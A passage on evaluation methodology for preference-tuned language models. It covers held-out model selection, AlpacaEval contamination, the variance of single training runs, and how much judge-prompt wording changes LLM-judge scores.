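Developers also need to make their earlier decisions without using the final evaluation. Wu and colleagues chose their training settings using PairRM's judgments on held-out prompts and kept the GPT-4 benchmarks for the final test. Tsai and colleagues warn that their results are optimistic if they also used the reported evaluation to choose the learning rate. They also found 13 of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions in their training data, though these are too few to change the outcome much.

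Finally, a difference of 2 or 3 points between methods is weak evidence without repeated training runs. If each method's score has a standard deviation of 3 points across runs, the difference between single runs of two methods has a standard deviation of 4.2 points. Averaging five runs of each method would reduce that to 1.9. Researchers also need to vary the judge prompt. Li and colleagues found that their leakage scores barely changed when they repeated the experiment, but rewording the Arena-Hard prompt raised the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7%.
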